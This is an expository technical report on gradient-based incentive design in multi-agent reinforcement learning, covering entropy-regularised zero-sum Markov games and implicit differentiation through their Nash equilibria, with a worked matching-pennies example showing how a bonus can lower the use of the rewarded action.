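# Gradient-based incentive design in multi-agent reinforcement learning: differentiating through the Nash equilibrium of a Markov game

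## What problem does the designer of incentives face?

Incentive design is the problem of choosing the rewards in a game so that players who pursue only their own interests behave as the designer wants. Governments do this with tolls, taxes and subsidies. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of surge pricing on ride-hailing platforms, which brings more drivers onto the road and deters some passengers. The designer changes only the rewards and leaves everyone free to choose.

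In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the players are computer programs that share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward. A designer who can alter part of their reward functions has much the same problem as a tax authority, but can rerun the players as often as the computing budget allows. Gradient-based methods improve the incentives in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the designer's loss. *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) began the study of these methods for two-player games that last many moves and in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) gives a newer method for the same problem. Both methods have to account for how the players will react to a new incentive, and then to each other's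 reactions.

### Games, policies and equilibria

A Markov game is a decision process with several players. At each step, every player sees the current state and picks an action. The state and the players' actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a chase on a grid, for example, the state is the pair of positions and the actions are moves. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains at each step, the other loses.

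A policy is a player's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It uses probabilities because a player may need to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can learn to beat a player who never does. The discounted value of a policy is the total reward a player can expect from it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

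A player's value in a Markov game depends on the opponent's strategy as well as its own. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows this with a game that alternates between two states whatever the players do. In the first state they play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the second state the row player's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the first row, and 2 and −1 in the second. If the row player chooses its first action 80 per cent of the time in both states, and the column player chooses its first action 25 per cent of the time, the row player's expected discounted payoff starting from matching pennies is 6.71, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It is that high because the column player is playing badly. When both play optimally, the row player's expected payoff is 4.74.

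A player's best response is a policy that earns it the most possible while the other players' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria have the same value.

Incentive design predicts the behavior of self-interested learners by assuming they will settle at the equilibrium. But Garrido-Merchán points out that a player whose opponent is still learning faces a changing environment, so the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer apply. In their theory, Wang and colleagues address this by using a solver that provably reaches the equilibrium.

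### A bonus that backfires

One example is a single round of matching pennies in which an extra payoff θ is added to the row player's reward in one cell. The column player's rewards are the negatives of the row player's.

| | Column player: first side | Column player: second side |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first side** | 1 + θ | −1 |
| **Row player: second side** | −1 | 1 |

We call this the bonus game. The designer controls only the number θ, the incentive parameter. If the designer wants the row player to use its first row more often, the obvious choice is to set θ = 1, so that a match on the first side pays 2.

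With the column player still mixing evenly, this looks right. The first row now yields ½·2 − ½·1 = 0.5 a round and the second yields nothing, so the row player ought to switch to the first row for good. But the bonus comes out of the column player's pocket. A column player who meets the first row every time will retreat to the second column. The row player then does better in the second row, the column player goes back to the first column, and the chase starts again. Play can rest only where neither has a reason to move. If p is the probability that the row player uses its first row, the column player has no preference between its columns when

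p(1 + θ) − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p).

The left side is the column player's average loss in the first column, and the right side is its average loss in the second. Solving gives p = 2/(4 + θ), and the same calculation for the row player gives the same probability for the first column. The formula holds for any θ above −2.

| θ | Use of the first row (and first column) | How often play lands on the bonus cell | Row player's average reward |
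|---|---|---|---|
| −2/3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

A bonus of 1 on a cell in the first row lowers the row's use from 0.50 to 0.40. The row player still profits from the bonus, because the column player now chooses the first column less often. To raise the first row's use to 0.60, the designer must instead put a fine of two thirds on that cell.

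This happens because the row player's mix has to keep the column player indifferent, so it depends on the column player's payoffs. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, a teaching note about a tennis serve, shows the same effect in isolation. When one of the receiver's payoffs rises to 90, the receiver's own mix stays at exactly 0.4 and only the server's mix changes. The bonus game would behave the same way if the designer paid θ from outside and left the column player's rewards alone. The row player would keep mixing evenly, and only the column player would shift. Both players shift in the bonus game because the zero-sum rule charges the bonus to the opponent. The observation is an old one, and *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) takes up a remark by von Neumann and Morgenstern about raising one payoff entry in a zero-sum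 two-by-two game.

A single decision-maker would never respond to a bonus on an action by using that action less. If it already preferred its current behaviour to an alternative that used the action less, the bonus would only strengthen that preference. A designer who relies on intuition from single-agent reward design can therefore mispredict the direction of an effect in a game, as well as its size.

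### The problem in two levels

Let φ stand for the policy parameters, the numbers that define both players' policies. They may be the entries of a table or the weights of neural networks. Let r(s, a; θ) be the rewards for joint action a in state s, which now depend on the incentive parameter; θ may be a whole list of numbers. For each θ the players have a different game to solve, and φ*(θ) denotes the policy parameters at its equilibrium. The designer has an objective f, which by convention measures loss. In this notation, which follows Wang and colleagues with small changes, the problem is:

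minimise f(θ, φ*(θ)) over θ,

where, for each player i, φ*ⁱ(θ) maximises Vⁱ(φⁱ, φ*⁻ⁱ(θ); θ) over φⁱ.

Here Vⁱ is player i's discounted value and −i denotes the opponent. The second line is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. This is a bilevel problem, because the objective of one optimisation depends on the solution of another. The designer's choice of θ is the upper level and the players' game is the lower level.

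In the bonus game φ consists of the two mixing probabilities, and a designer who wants 60 per cent use of the first row can take f = (p − 0.6)². Since θ does not appear in this f, the designer can influence it only through the equilibrium. Minimising f over θ and p together does not solve the problem, because it gives p = 0.6 for any θ and the players would not stay there. Another shortcut adds the designer's objective to the players' own rewards, so that a single solver can handle everything. Wang and colleagues reject this because it does not guarantee finding the equilibrium that is best for the designer. It also changes the problem, since players who care about the designer's goal are no longer purely self-interested.

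In other versions of the problem, the designer bears a cost for the incentives it offers. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026), a leader offers side payments to several followers and subtracts a multiple of their cost from its own return. The followers do not affect one another, however, so each solves a separate single-agent problem, and a chase like the one in the bonus game cannot occur.

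In the zero-sum setting, the players' summed reward cannot serve as the designer's objective f. Wang and colleagues require the rewards to remain zero-sum after the incentive is added, so a coin that adds 0.5 to one player's total takes 0.5 from the other's. The players' payoffs therefore add up to zero at every step, for every θ and every pair of policies, which leaves a designer who maximises their sum with a constant objective. Wang and colleagues mention higher social welfare as a reason to prefer one equilibrium to another, but welfare in the sense of summed reward is the same at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so f has to capture something the players' rewards do not measure.

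In both of their test games, the designer wants the players to explore a grid on which they would otherwise soon come to a standstill. The loss falls as they visit more squares. In Zheng and colleagues' game, a sentinel must catch an intruder before it reaches a target, and the designer wants the sentinel to stay out of six restricted cells, which represent dangerous or private areas. The loss counts the sentinel's visits to those cells. A simple penalty for entering them might not work well, because in a zero-sum game any penalty for the sentinel is a reward for the intruder, who may then try to lure the sentinel into them.

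### From duopolies to Markov games

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) traces the problem to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied duopolies, markets with two sellers, in 1934. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move, anticipating how a follower will respond after observing it. Committing first can raise the leader's payoff. In a small example of Garrido-Merchán's, the leader earns 2 when both players move at once and 3.5 when it can first commit to playing each of its two actions with equal probability. An incentive designer is a leader whose move is to change the followers' payoffs, and control theorists were analysing leader–follower problems of this kind by the 1970s.

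Liu and colleagues treat incentive design as a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints, a class of problem from optimisation theory in which some of the variables must form an equilibrium. Luo, Pang and Ralph published a book on this class in 1996. Liu and colleagues note that such problems have a reputation for being intractable, and that even a first derivative is hard to obtain.

A separate line of work started with a designer who does not know what the agents want. In *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018), the designer first chooses a desired joint action, then looks for incentives that make it an equilibrium, learning the agents' preferences along the way. At an equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by slightly changing its action, so the derivative of each agent's cost with respect to its own action is zero. The designer knows how its incentive contributes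 to that derivative, so the zero condition gives a linear equation in the unknown preferences. Each round of play adds another equation.

This line of research is still active. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the planner alternates between incentives that help it learn about the agents and incentives that use what it has learned so far. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) applies adaptive incentive design to games that unfold over time, where the planner again has to estimate the agents' costs.

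Ratliff and Fiez's agents choose continuous quantities, such as how much to consume, in a game without states. The move to Markov games added states and learned policies, and also changed what the designer does not know. Wang and colleagues' designer knows the reward functions and can have the game solved on demand, so it has no hidden preferences to infer, but it does not know how the equilibrium will change with θ. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) connects the two lines of work by using adaptive incentive design as its motivating example for optimisation over a zero-sum Markov game.

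### What a gradient would add

In the bonus game, one line of algebra gives φ*(θ), but nobody has such a formula for a Markov game with learned policies. The designer chooses θ, waits while the players train, and gets back a pair of policies. Wang and colleagues call the equilibrium a black box because the designer sees these policies but can't directly see how they would have differed under a slightly different θ.

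One can work with a black box by trial and error, as Mguni and colleagues did in 2019 with a search method that uses earlier trials to choose each new one. Every trial requires solving the whole game, which may be tolerable with one or two incentive parameters. The smaller of Zheng and colleagues' test problems has five states and three actions per player, with a separate incentive for every combination, or 45 parameters in total. A grid with ten values for each would require solving the game 10⁴⁵ times. Even finding which small change to the current θ would help most takes 46 solutions if the designer changes the parameters one at a time.

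The designer can answer that question with a gradient, which requires solving only one game and doing some further computation. This gradient, called the hypergradient, is the total derivative of the designer's objective with respect to θ, including the effect that passes through the equilibrium. In the bonus game at θ = 0, the slope of p is −1/8, so the hypergradient of (p − 0.6)² is 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) × (−1/8) = 0.025. Because it is positive, the designer should lower θ, and a step in that direction moves p towards 0.6. A designer who held the column player at an even mix when computing the derivative would raise θ instead and move further from the target with every update.

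The saving is limited because, as Liu and colleagues observe, the standard approach still requires the designer to solve the game again before each update, since the derivative is calculated at the equilibrium for the current θ. Following the gradient may also lead to a point where no small change helps, even though a distant θ would do better.

The equilibrium must also change smoothly with θ, or there is no derivative to compute. In the bonus game, it jumps at θ = −2. As θ falls towards −2, the row player's probability of playing the first row rises towards 1. Below −2, the second row is better whatever the column player does, so that probability is 0. At exactly −2, every probability from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium policy for the row player, so φ*(θ) is not a single pair of policies. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues therefore both alter the game slightly before differentiating,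 by adding a reward for random play.

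## Why is the game regularised before its equilibrium is differentiated?

A zero-sum game has only one value, but it can have many equilibrium policies, and the designer's objective depends on the policies. At θ = −2, where the equilibrium of the bonus game jumps, the row player receives −1 at every equilibrium, but the designer's loss (p − 0.6)² can be anything from 0 to 0.36, because the game does not determine which equilibrium is played. The jump does not appear in the value, which falls to −1 as θ falls to −2 and stays there as θ falls further.

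Both problems arise because a player that gets the same reward from two actions may mix them in any proportion, and an arbitrarily small change in θ can make it strictly prefer one of them. Regularisation adds a term to each player's reward that makes the player prefer one mixture to all others.

### One player and one threshold

Without regularisation, a single player choosing between an action with reward θ and one with reward 0 always takes the first when θ is positive and never when θ is negative. The probability of the first action is therefore a step function of θ, with no derivative at θ = 0 and a derivative of zero everywhere else. The zero derivative is as much of a problem as the jump, because a designer at θ = −0.3 who wants the player to use the first action more often computes a gradient of zero and cannot tell from it that raising θ above 0 would help.

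Now let the player also earn λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the player always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, at an even mix. The player now maximises pθ + λH(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = λ log(p/(1 − p)), and solving for p gives

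p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ/λ)).

Regularisation turns the step into an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p)/λ. At θ = 0 the slope is 1/(4λ), or 2.5 when λ = 0.1. At θ = −0.3, with the same λ, it is about 0.45, so the designer can now tell which way to change θ. Most of the change in p occurs within about 3λ of the threshold, and beyond that the curve is nearly as flat as the original step.

### The regularised Markov game

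With two players, each earns a bonus for its own randomness and pays for the opponent's. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, player i's reward for the joint action a in state s becomes

rⁱ(s, a; θ) − λ log πⁱ(aⁱ|s) + λ log π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ|s),

where πⁱ(aⁱ|s) is the probability that player i's policy gives to the action it took. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the middle term is a bonus, and it is larger for less likely actions. Averaged over the players' choices, the two extra terms come to λ times player i's entropy minus λ times the opponent's. The regularised value is the expected discounted sum of these rewards:

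E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rⁱ(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + λH(πⁱ(·|sₜ)) − λH(π⁻ⁱ(·|sₜ)) ) ].

Subtracting the opponent's entropy keeps the game zero-sum. The subtraction does not change behaviour in a single round, because a player cannot affect the opponent's entropy, but it does over many moves, because a player can steer towards states where the opponent plays more predictably.

With entropy in the rewards, the best response to a fixed opponent in a single-round game has an explicit form. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(u/λ), where u is the action's expected payoff against that opponent. This is the softmax formula, and the S-shaped curve is its two-action case. An exponential is never zero, so no action ever drops out of use. This matters for differentiation because, without regularisation, equilibrium policies change abruptly when an action drops out, as the first row does at θ = −2.

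The regularised equilibrium is also unique. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, attribute this to strong concavity. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so many policies may maximise it. Adding entropy, which is strongly concave, leaves only one best response to each opposing policy. If there were two equilibria, the row player's policy from the first and the column player's policy from the second would also form an equilibrium, as in any zero-sum game. The row player's two policies would then both be best responses to the same column policy, so they must be the same policy. The same argument applies to the column player.

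Markov games need a further step, because a player's value is not concave in its policy when the policy also affects which states are reached. Each state is therefore treated as a single-round game. Given a guess at the value of every state, the payoff for a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving the regularised game in each state gives new values, which replace the guess, and the step is repeated. Cen and colleagues prove that each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process has only one fixed point. At that point, each state has a definite payoff table and hence a single equilibrium.

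*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) derives the same result from best responses, assuming that play can start in any state. It also shows that, with regularisation weight λ, a player that departs from its best response loses at least an amount proportional to λ times the square of the distance. This lower bound shrinks as λ does and is zero at λ = 0.

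### Other regularisers

Entropy is one of many possible regularisers. Zheng and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one pair of equilibrium policies for every value of the incentive parameter if, in each state, the added term is strongly convex in the value-minimising player's policy and strongly concave in the value-maximising player's policy. Strong convexity and strong concavity mean that the function curves upwards or downwards, respectively, at least as much as some fixed parabola. The amount of curvature can differ between players and between states, so one player's policy may be more random than the other's. Zheng and colleagues believe this is the most general uniqueness result for such games.

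The result also covers a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). In a single-round game, the player's best response is then proportional to π_ref(a) exp(u/λ), which shifts the reference policy towards actions with higher payoffs. If the reference policy is uniform, subtracting the penalty is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. A designer could use another reference policy to represent the players' existing habits.

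An equilibrium can be unique without being differentiable everywhere. Suppose we replace the entropy bonus for the single player with payoffs θ and 0 with the penalty (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²). This penalty is strongly convex, so the player has one best choice, which is p = ½ + θ/(2λ) for θ between −λ and λ. Outside that range p stays at 0 or 1. The best choice no longer jumps as θ changes, but it has corners at θ = −λ and θ = λ, and its gradient beyond them is again exactly zero. Entropy avoids the corners because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

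The policies are unique, but the parameters φ that define them may not be. For example, a softmax policy computed from a table of scores stays the same if every score in a state goes up by 1. Zheng and colleagues point out that this does not affect the designer's objective, which depends only on the policies.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) regularises one player's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, rather than the randomness of the players' choices. Penalising the squared length of this measure makes that player's best response unique and ensures that it shifts by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the opponent's policy. The penalty is meant to stop gradient-based learners from cycling. A stable response from one player is enough for that purpose, but an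 incentive designer needs both players' policies to be unique.

### How large can λ be?

The designer cares about the original game, but the regularised equilibrium only approximates one of its equilibria. A standard measure of the error is ε, the total that the two players could gain in the original game if each switched to a best response while the other's policy stayed fixed.

A bound on ε follows from the size of the entropy terms. At the regularised equilibrium, no player can raise its regularised value by deviating. Its ordinary reward may still rise, but only by as much as the entropy terms fall. With |A₁| and |A₂| actions for the two players, those terms lie between −λ log|A₂| and λ log|A₁| at each step for player 1, so they can fall by at most λ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|) a step. Over the whole game that comes to λ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)/(1 − γ). The same limit holds for the two players' gains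 added together. Wang and colleagues allow an equal amount for the error of the solver, which gives the condition

λ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / (2(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and five actions per player, λ must be no more than about 0.00016. The limit is this low partly because ε = 0.1 is a strict target. Rewards in Wang and colleagues' setting lie between −1 and 1, so a discounted total can reach 100, which is a thousand times ε. With ε = 10, λ could be 0.016.

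The condition is sufficient, and a larger λ may also work. Garrido-Merchán computes the regularised equilibria for a payoff table that matches the bonus game at θ = 1. This report adds the last column below, which gives the players' combined gain from deviating, calculated from those equilibria.

| λ | Use of the first row | Use of the first column | Combined gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
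| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

In a single-round game where each player has two actions, the players' combined gain from deviating from an exact regularised equilibrium is at most 1.39λ. At λ = 0.05, this bound is 0.07, more than four times the actual gain.

A more serious weakness of the bound is that it concerns the players' payoffs, whereas the designer's loss depends on their actions. Garrido-Merchán warns that a pair of policies can be far from every exact equilibrium even when neither player can gain much by deviating. For example, at θ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 the single player takes the first action 52 per cent of the time, although it would always take it without regularisation. This lowers the player's payoff by less than 0.005, but the designer's estimate of how often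 the player takes the first action is wrong by 48 percentage points. A small ε therefore does not show that the designer's objective is nearly the same in both games.

Making λ very small brings back the original difficulty. At λ = 0.00016, the single player's response has a slope of about 1,600 at the threshold. At θ = −0.3, the slope is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, so the designer can't tell which way to change θ, as with the step. Solvers also slow down, since the number of iterations that Cen and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly as 1/λ. A large λ makes the slopes gentle and the game quick to solve, but that game may no longer be one the designer cares about. In the bonus game, a λ above 1 even reverses the effect of a small bonus on the row player's policy.

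One compromise is to start with a large λ and lower it gradually. The equilibrium at each λ is a good starting point for computing the next, and Zeng and colleagues prove that gradient-based players reach an equilibrium of the original game if λ is lowered on a suitable schedule. Lowering λ helps the players more than the designer, who still has to stop at a positive λ if the original equilibrium has no derivative at the current θ.

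### Do learning agents play the regularised equilibrium?

Many reinforcement-learning programs choose actions with a softmax over estimated values at a fixed temperature, which plays the role of λ. Garrido-Merchán observes that if two such learners settle while playing each other, they settle at the regularised equilibrium. The regularised game describes these agents exactly, so the right λ is the temperature they use, and shrinking λ to get closer to the Nash equilibrium would make the designer's predictions worse.

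*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that smooth fictitious play, in which players make softmax responses to their opponents' past behaviour, converges to the regularised equilibrium in single-round zero-sum games on a network. But the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments use a variant of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that adjusts its temperature as it learns, so no single λ describes their play throughout training.

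Economists call the regularised equilibrium of a single-round game the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995 as a model of imperfect players. Each player perceives its payoffs with some random error and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the player's choice probabilities are exactly those given by the softmax. Better actions are more likely but never certain, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the model can describe people who depart from Nash predictions.

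On this reading, λ is a property of the players that one can estimate. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) treats 1/λ as the players' level of rationality and learns it from their play. It builds on *What game are we playing?* (2018), in which Ling, Fang and Kolter differentiated through the regularised equilibrium of a zero-sum game to infer unknown payoffs from observed behaviour. This is close to the designer's problem in reverse. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) extends this kind of inference to Markov games.

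*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) argues that in some games λ cannot fall all the way to zero, even as players gain experience, because beyond a certain precision the players' responses to one another no longer converge well.

Doubling every payoff in a game changes its regularised equilibrium but not its Nash equilibria, because regularised policies depend on payoffs divided by λ. Doubling the payoffs therefore has the same effect on these policies as halving λ. If players really are noisy in this way, a designer can make their choices less noisy by scaling up all the payoffs, and the same incentive may work differently on players with a different λ.

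## How is the gradient through the equilibrium derived?

Wang and colleagues' method, Differentiable Arbitrating, uses implicit differentiation to find how the equilibrium changes with θ, and it needs only the policies at the end of training. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change in its policy. The same must be true of the new equilibrium after θ changes, and this is enough to work out how both policies move. An alternative is to differentiate through the whole training run, since every update the players make depends on their rewards and therefore on θ. Wang and colleagues reject this because long runs exhaust the computer's memory and cause numerical problems.

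### Differentiating the equilibrium condition

Let V¹ and V² now stand for the players' regularised values. A player's policy gradient is the derivative of its own value with respect to its own parameters, and u stacks the two players' gradients:

u(θ, φ) = (∂V¹/∂φ¹, ∂V²/∂φ²).

So u is a list of slopes, one for each policy parameter. At the equilibrium they are all zero, because a player with a nonzero slope could gain by moving a little in that direction:

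u(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0.

This step relies on the entropy bonus, which keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The slope at a maximum inside that range is zero, but in the unregularised bonus game with θ below −2, the row player plays p = 0, where the slope of its payoff is negative.

In a Markov game, a player's value also depends on the starting state, and Wang and colleagues average u over starting states. The derivation holds even if the weights in this average change with θ. The equilibrium policies are best responses from every starting state, so the slopes are zero in each state and their weighted average is zero for any weights.

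The equation holds at every θ, so its left side stays at zero as θ changes, and its total derivative is zero too:

∇θu + ∇φu · dφ*/dθ = 0.

The first term is the change in the players' slopes when the incentive changes and nobody reacts. The second is the change in the same slopes when both players move. At the new equilibrium the slopes are zero again, so the two terms must cancel. Solving for the movement gives

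dφ*/dθ = −[∇φu]⁻¹ ∇θu.

The matrix ∇φu is the equilibrium Jacobian. Its diagonal blocks show how each player's policy parameters affect that player's own gradient, and its off-diagonal blocks show how they affect the opponent's gradient. With d policy parameters and m incentive parameters, ∇φu is d × d and ∇θu is d × m.

The designer's loss f changes with θ directly, for example if incentives cost money, and also through the policies. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

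∇θf + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇φf,

where ᵀ marks a transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Substituting the formula for dφ*/dθ gives

∇θf − (∇θu)ᵀ [∇φuᵀ]⁻¹ ∇φf.

Every term takes its value at the current equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues had already published the formula for dφ*/dθ in 2022, for stateless games where each player chooses a list of numbers. The two papers share two authors, Boyi Liu and Zhaoran Wang. In the Markov game, policy parameters replace the chosen numbers, and policy gradients replace the derivatives of a known payoff function.

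### Both players' reactions in the bonus game

In the bonus game the policy parameters can simply be p, the probability that the row player uses its first row, and q, the probability that the column player uses its first column. Multiplying out the payoff table and adding the entropy terms gives

V¹ = (4 + θ)pq − 2p − 2q + 1 + λH(p) − λH(q),

and V² = −V¹. The two slopes are

(4 + θ)q − 2 − λ log(p/(1 − p)) for the row player, and

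2 − (4 + θ)p − λ log(q/(1 − q)) for the column player.

At θ = 0, both slopes are zero at p = q = ½ for any λ. Raising θ slightly with p and q fixed changes the slopes at rates q = ½ and −p = −½. The bonus pushes the row player toward its first row, more strongly when the column player uses the first column more often, and pushes the column player away from that column. Neither rate depends on λ, and Wang and colleagues show that this holds in general. The entropy terms do not involve θ, so ∇θu is the same as in the unregularised game with the same policies.

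Write p′ and q′ for the rates at which the equilibrium probabilities change with θ. The requirement that both slopes remain zero becomes

−4λp′ + 4q′ + ½ = 0,

−4p′ − 4λq′ − ½ = 0.

The coefficients of p′ and q′ form the equilibrium Jacobian, and the constants are ∇θu. The solution is

p′ = (λ − 1)/(8(1 + λ²)) and q′ = −(1 + λ)/(8(1 + λ²)).

| λ | p′ | q′ | p′ if the column player did not react |
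|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | no finite value |
| 0.1 | −0.111 | −0.136 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.050 | −0.150 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.025 | −0.075 | 0.0625 |

At λ = 0.5, a small bonus lowers the probability of playing the first row at a rate of 0.05 per unit of bonus. Solving the whole game again at θ = 0.1 confirms this, with p = 0.495 and q = 0.485. Holding the column player fixed sets q′ to zero in the first equation and gives p′ = 1/(8λ) = +0.25, which has the wrong sign and five times the correct magnitude.

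Rearranging the first equation shows where the sign changes:

p′ = 1/(8λ) + q′/λ.

At λ = 0.5 the bonus itself contributes +0.25. The column player's retreat from the first column contributes −0.15/0.5 = −0.30, which outweighs it.

Solving the two equations together gives the right answer at both λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. One could instead trace the reactions one after another, starting with each player's response to the bonus alone (0.25 for the row player and −0.25 for the column player) and then repeatedly letting each respond to the other's latest move. At λ = 2 the estimates converge to the right values. At λ = 0.5 they diverge because each reaction is twice as large as the move it responds to, and the estimates of p′ run 0.25, −0.25, −1.25, 0.75, 4.75 and so on.

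The last row of the table shows the effect of heavy regularisation. At λ = 2, the column player stays so close to random play that it barely responds to the bonus, and the row player's probability of playing its first row changes at a rate of +0.025, compared with −0.125 without regularisation. The discrepancy persists at larger bonuses. With λ = 2, the row player uses its first row at least half the time for any bonus up to about 5, where the unregularised equilibrium probability is only 22 per cent.

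The prediction of +0.025 is correct if players actually choose with a softmax at temperature 2. But if the designer added entropy only to make the equilibrium differentiable, every update goes the wrong way for the original game, even though the derivative is exact for the regularised one. The designer can't detect this from the formula alone, but can check by recomputing the gradient at a smaller λ and seeing whether its sign changes.

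### One linear system instead of an inverse

The matrix dφ*/dθ contains more than the designer needs. The small test problem of Zheng and colleagues has 45 incentive parameters, and its two players have 30 policy parameters in total if every action in every state has its own score. The matrix then has 1,350 entries, which the chain rule reduces to a gradient of 45 numbers.

The adjoint form skips the large matrix by doing the multiplication in a different order. The designer first solves

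∇φuᵀ w = ∇φf

for a list w with one number per policy parameter, and then computes the hypergradient as

∇θf − (∇θu)ᵀ w.

This takes one linear system however many incentives there are, and no explicit inverse.

If the slope for one policy parameter rises by a small amount, the equilibrium shifts slightly, and the designer's loss falls by that amount times the parameter's entry in w. In the bonus game at θ = 0 and λ = 0.5, with the loss (p − 0.6)² from the first section, the derivative of the loss is −0.2 in p and zero in q, and the solution is w = (0.02, 0.04). Although the loss depends directly only on the row player's policy, raising the column player's slope lowers it twice as much as raising the row player's slope by the same amount. The bonus raises the row player's slope at a rate of ½, which lowers the loss at a rate of 0.01. It also lowers the column player's slope at a rate of ½,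 which raises the loss at a rate of 0.02. The hypergradient is −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01, so the designer should reduce θ.

Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both leave the transpose in the first equation out of their final formulas. The omission makes no difference if the equilibrium Jacobian is symmetric, as it is in the market for polluting goods where Liu and colleagues test a tax. In a zero-sum game the Jacobian is generally not symmetric, because the players react to each other in opposite ways. Without the transpose, the calculation for the bonus game gives −0.03 instead of +0.01, so the designer would raise θ and move away from the target. Applying the chain rule to the formula for dφ*/dθ, which is correct in both papers, avoids this error.

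*What game are we playing?* avoids the problem in single-round games by differentiating one function for both players. In a zero-sum game V² = −V¹, so the column player's derivatives are those of V¹ with the sign reversed. The derivatives of V¹ with respect to all the parameters are zero at the equilibrium, like u, and their Jacobian is symmetric because it contains the second derivatives of a single function. Solving one linear system with this matrix gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry in the payoff table. The paper's solver finds the equilibrium by Newton's method, which uses the same matrix, so most of the computation for this gradient is already done when training ends.

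### Why zero-sum structure helps

The formula requires the equilibrium Jacobian to be invertible. Liu and colleagues state this condition explicitly, while Wang and colleagues give the formula without it. In a zero-sum game, there is a simple argument that the Jacobian is invertible if each player's value curves strictly downwards in its own parameters.

Call the matrix J and split it into blocks:

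| | Change in φ¹ | Change in φ² |
|---|---|---|
| **Slopes of player 1** | A | B |
| **Slopes of player 2** | −Bᵀ | D |

Here A contains the second derivatives of V¹ with respect to player 1's parameters, and D contains the second derivatives of V² with respect to player 2's. The off-diagonal blocks contain the mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to each player's parameters. Because V² = −V¹, each off-diagonal block is the negative transpose of the other.

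Now take any change x = (x¹, x²) in the two players' parameters and compute xᵀJx. The block B contributes x¹ᵀBx², the block −Bᵀ contributes the same number with the opposite sign, and what remains is

xᵀJx = x¹ᵀAx¹ + x²ᵀDx².

If both values curve strictly downwards, the right side is negative for every nonzero x. Jx is then also nonzero, because Jx = 0 would make xᵀJx zero, so the square matrix J is invertible. This holds however strongly the players interact, because the two halves of the interaction cancel in xᵀJx, which depends only on the symmetric part of J. In a coordination game the two halves add instead, and J can become singular.

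The cancellation requires V¹ and V² to sum to zero after regularisation, which is one reason for subtracting the opponent's entropy from each player's objective. Without that subtraction, the sum of the two values in a multi-step game would depend jointly on both players' parameters, and the off-diagonal blocks would no longer cancel exactly.

At the equilibrium, neither player's value curves upwards, because each player is at a maximum. Entropy makes the curvature strictly negative. Zeng and colleagues' lower bound on the value a player loses by leaving a best response shows that the value is not flat in any direction that changes the policy.

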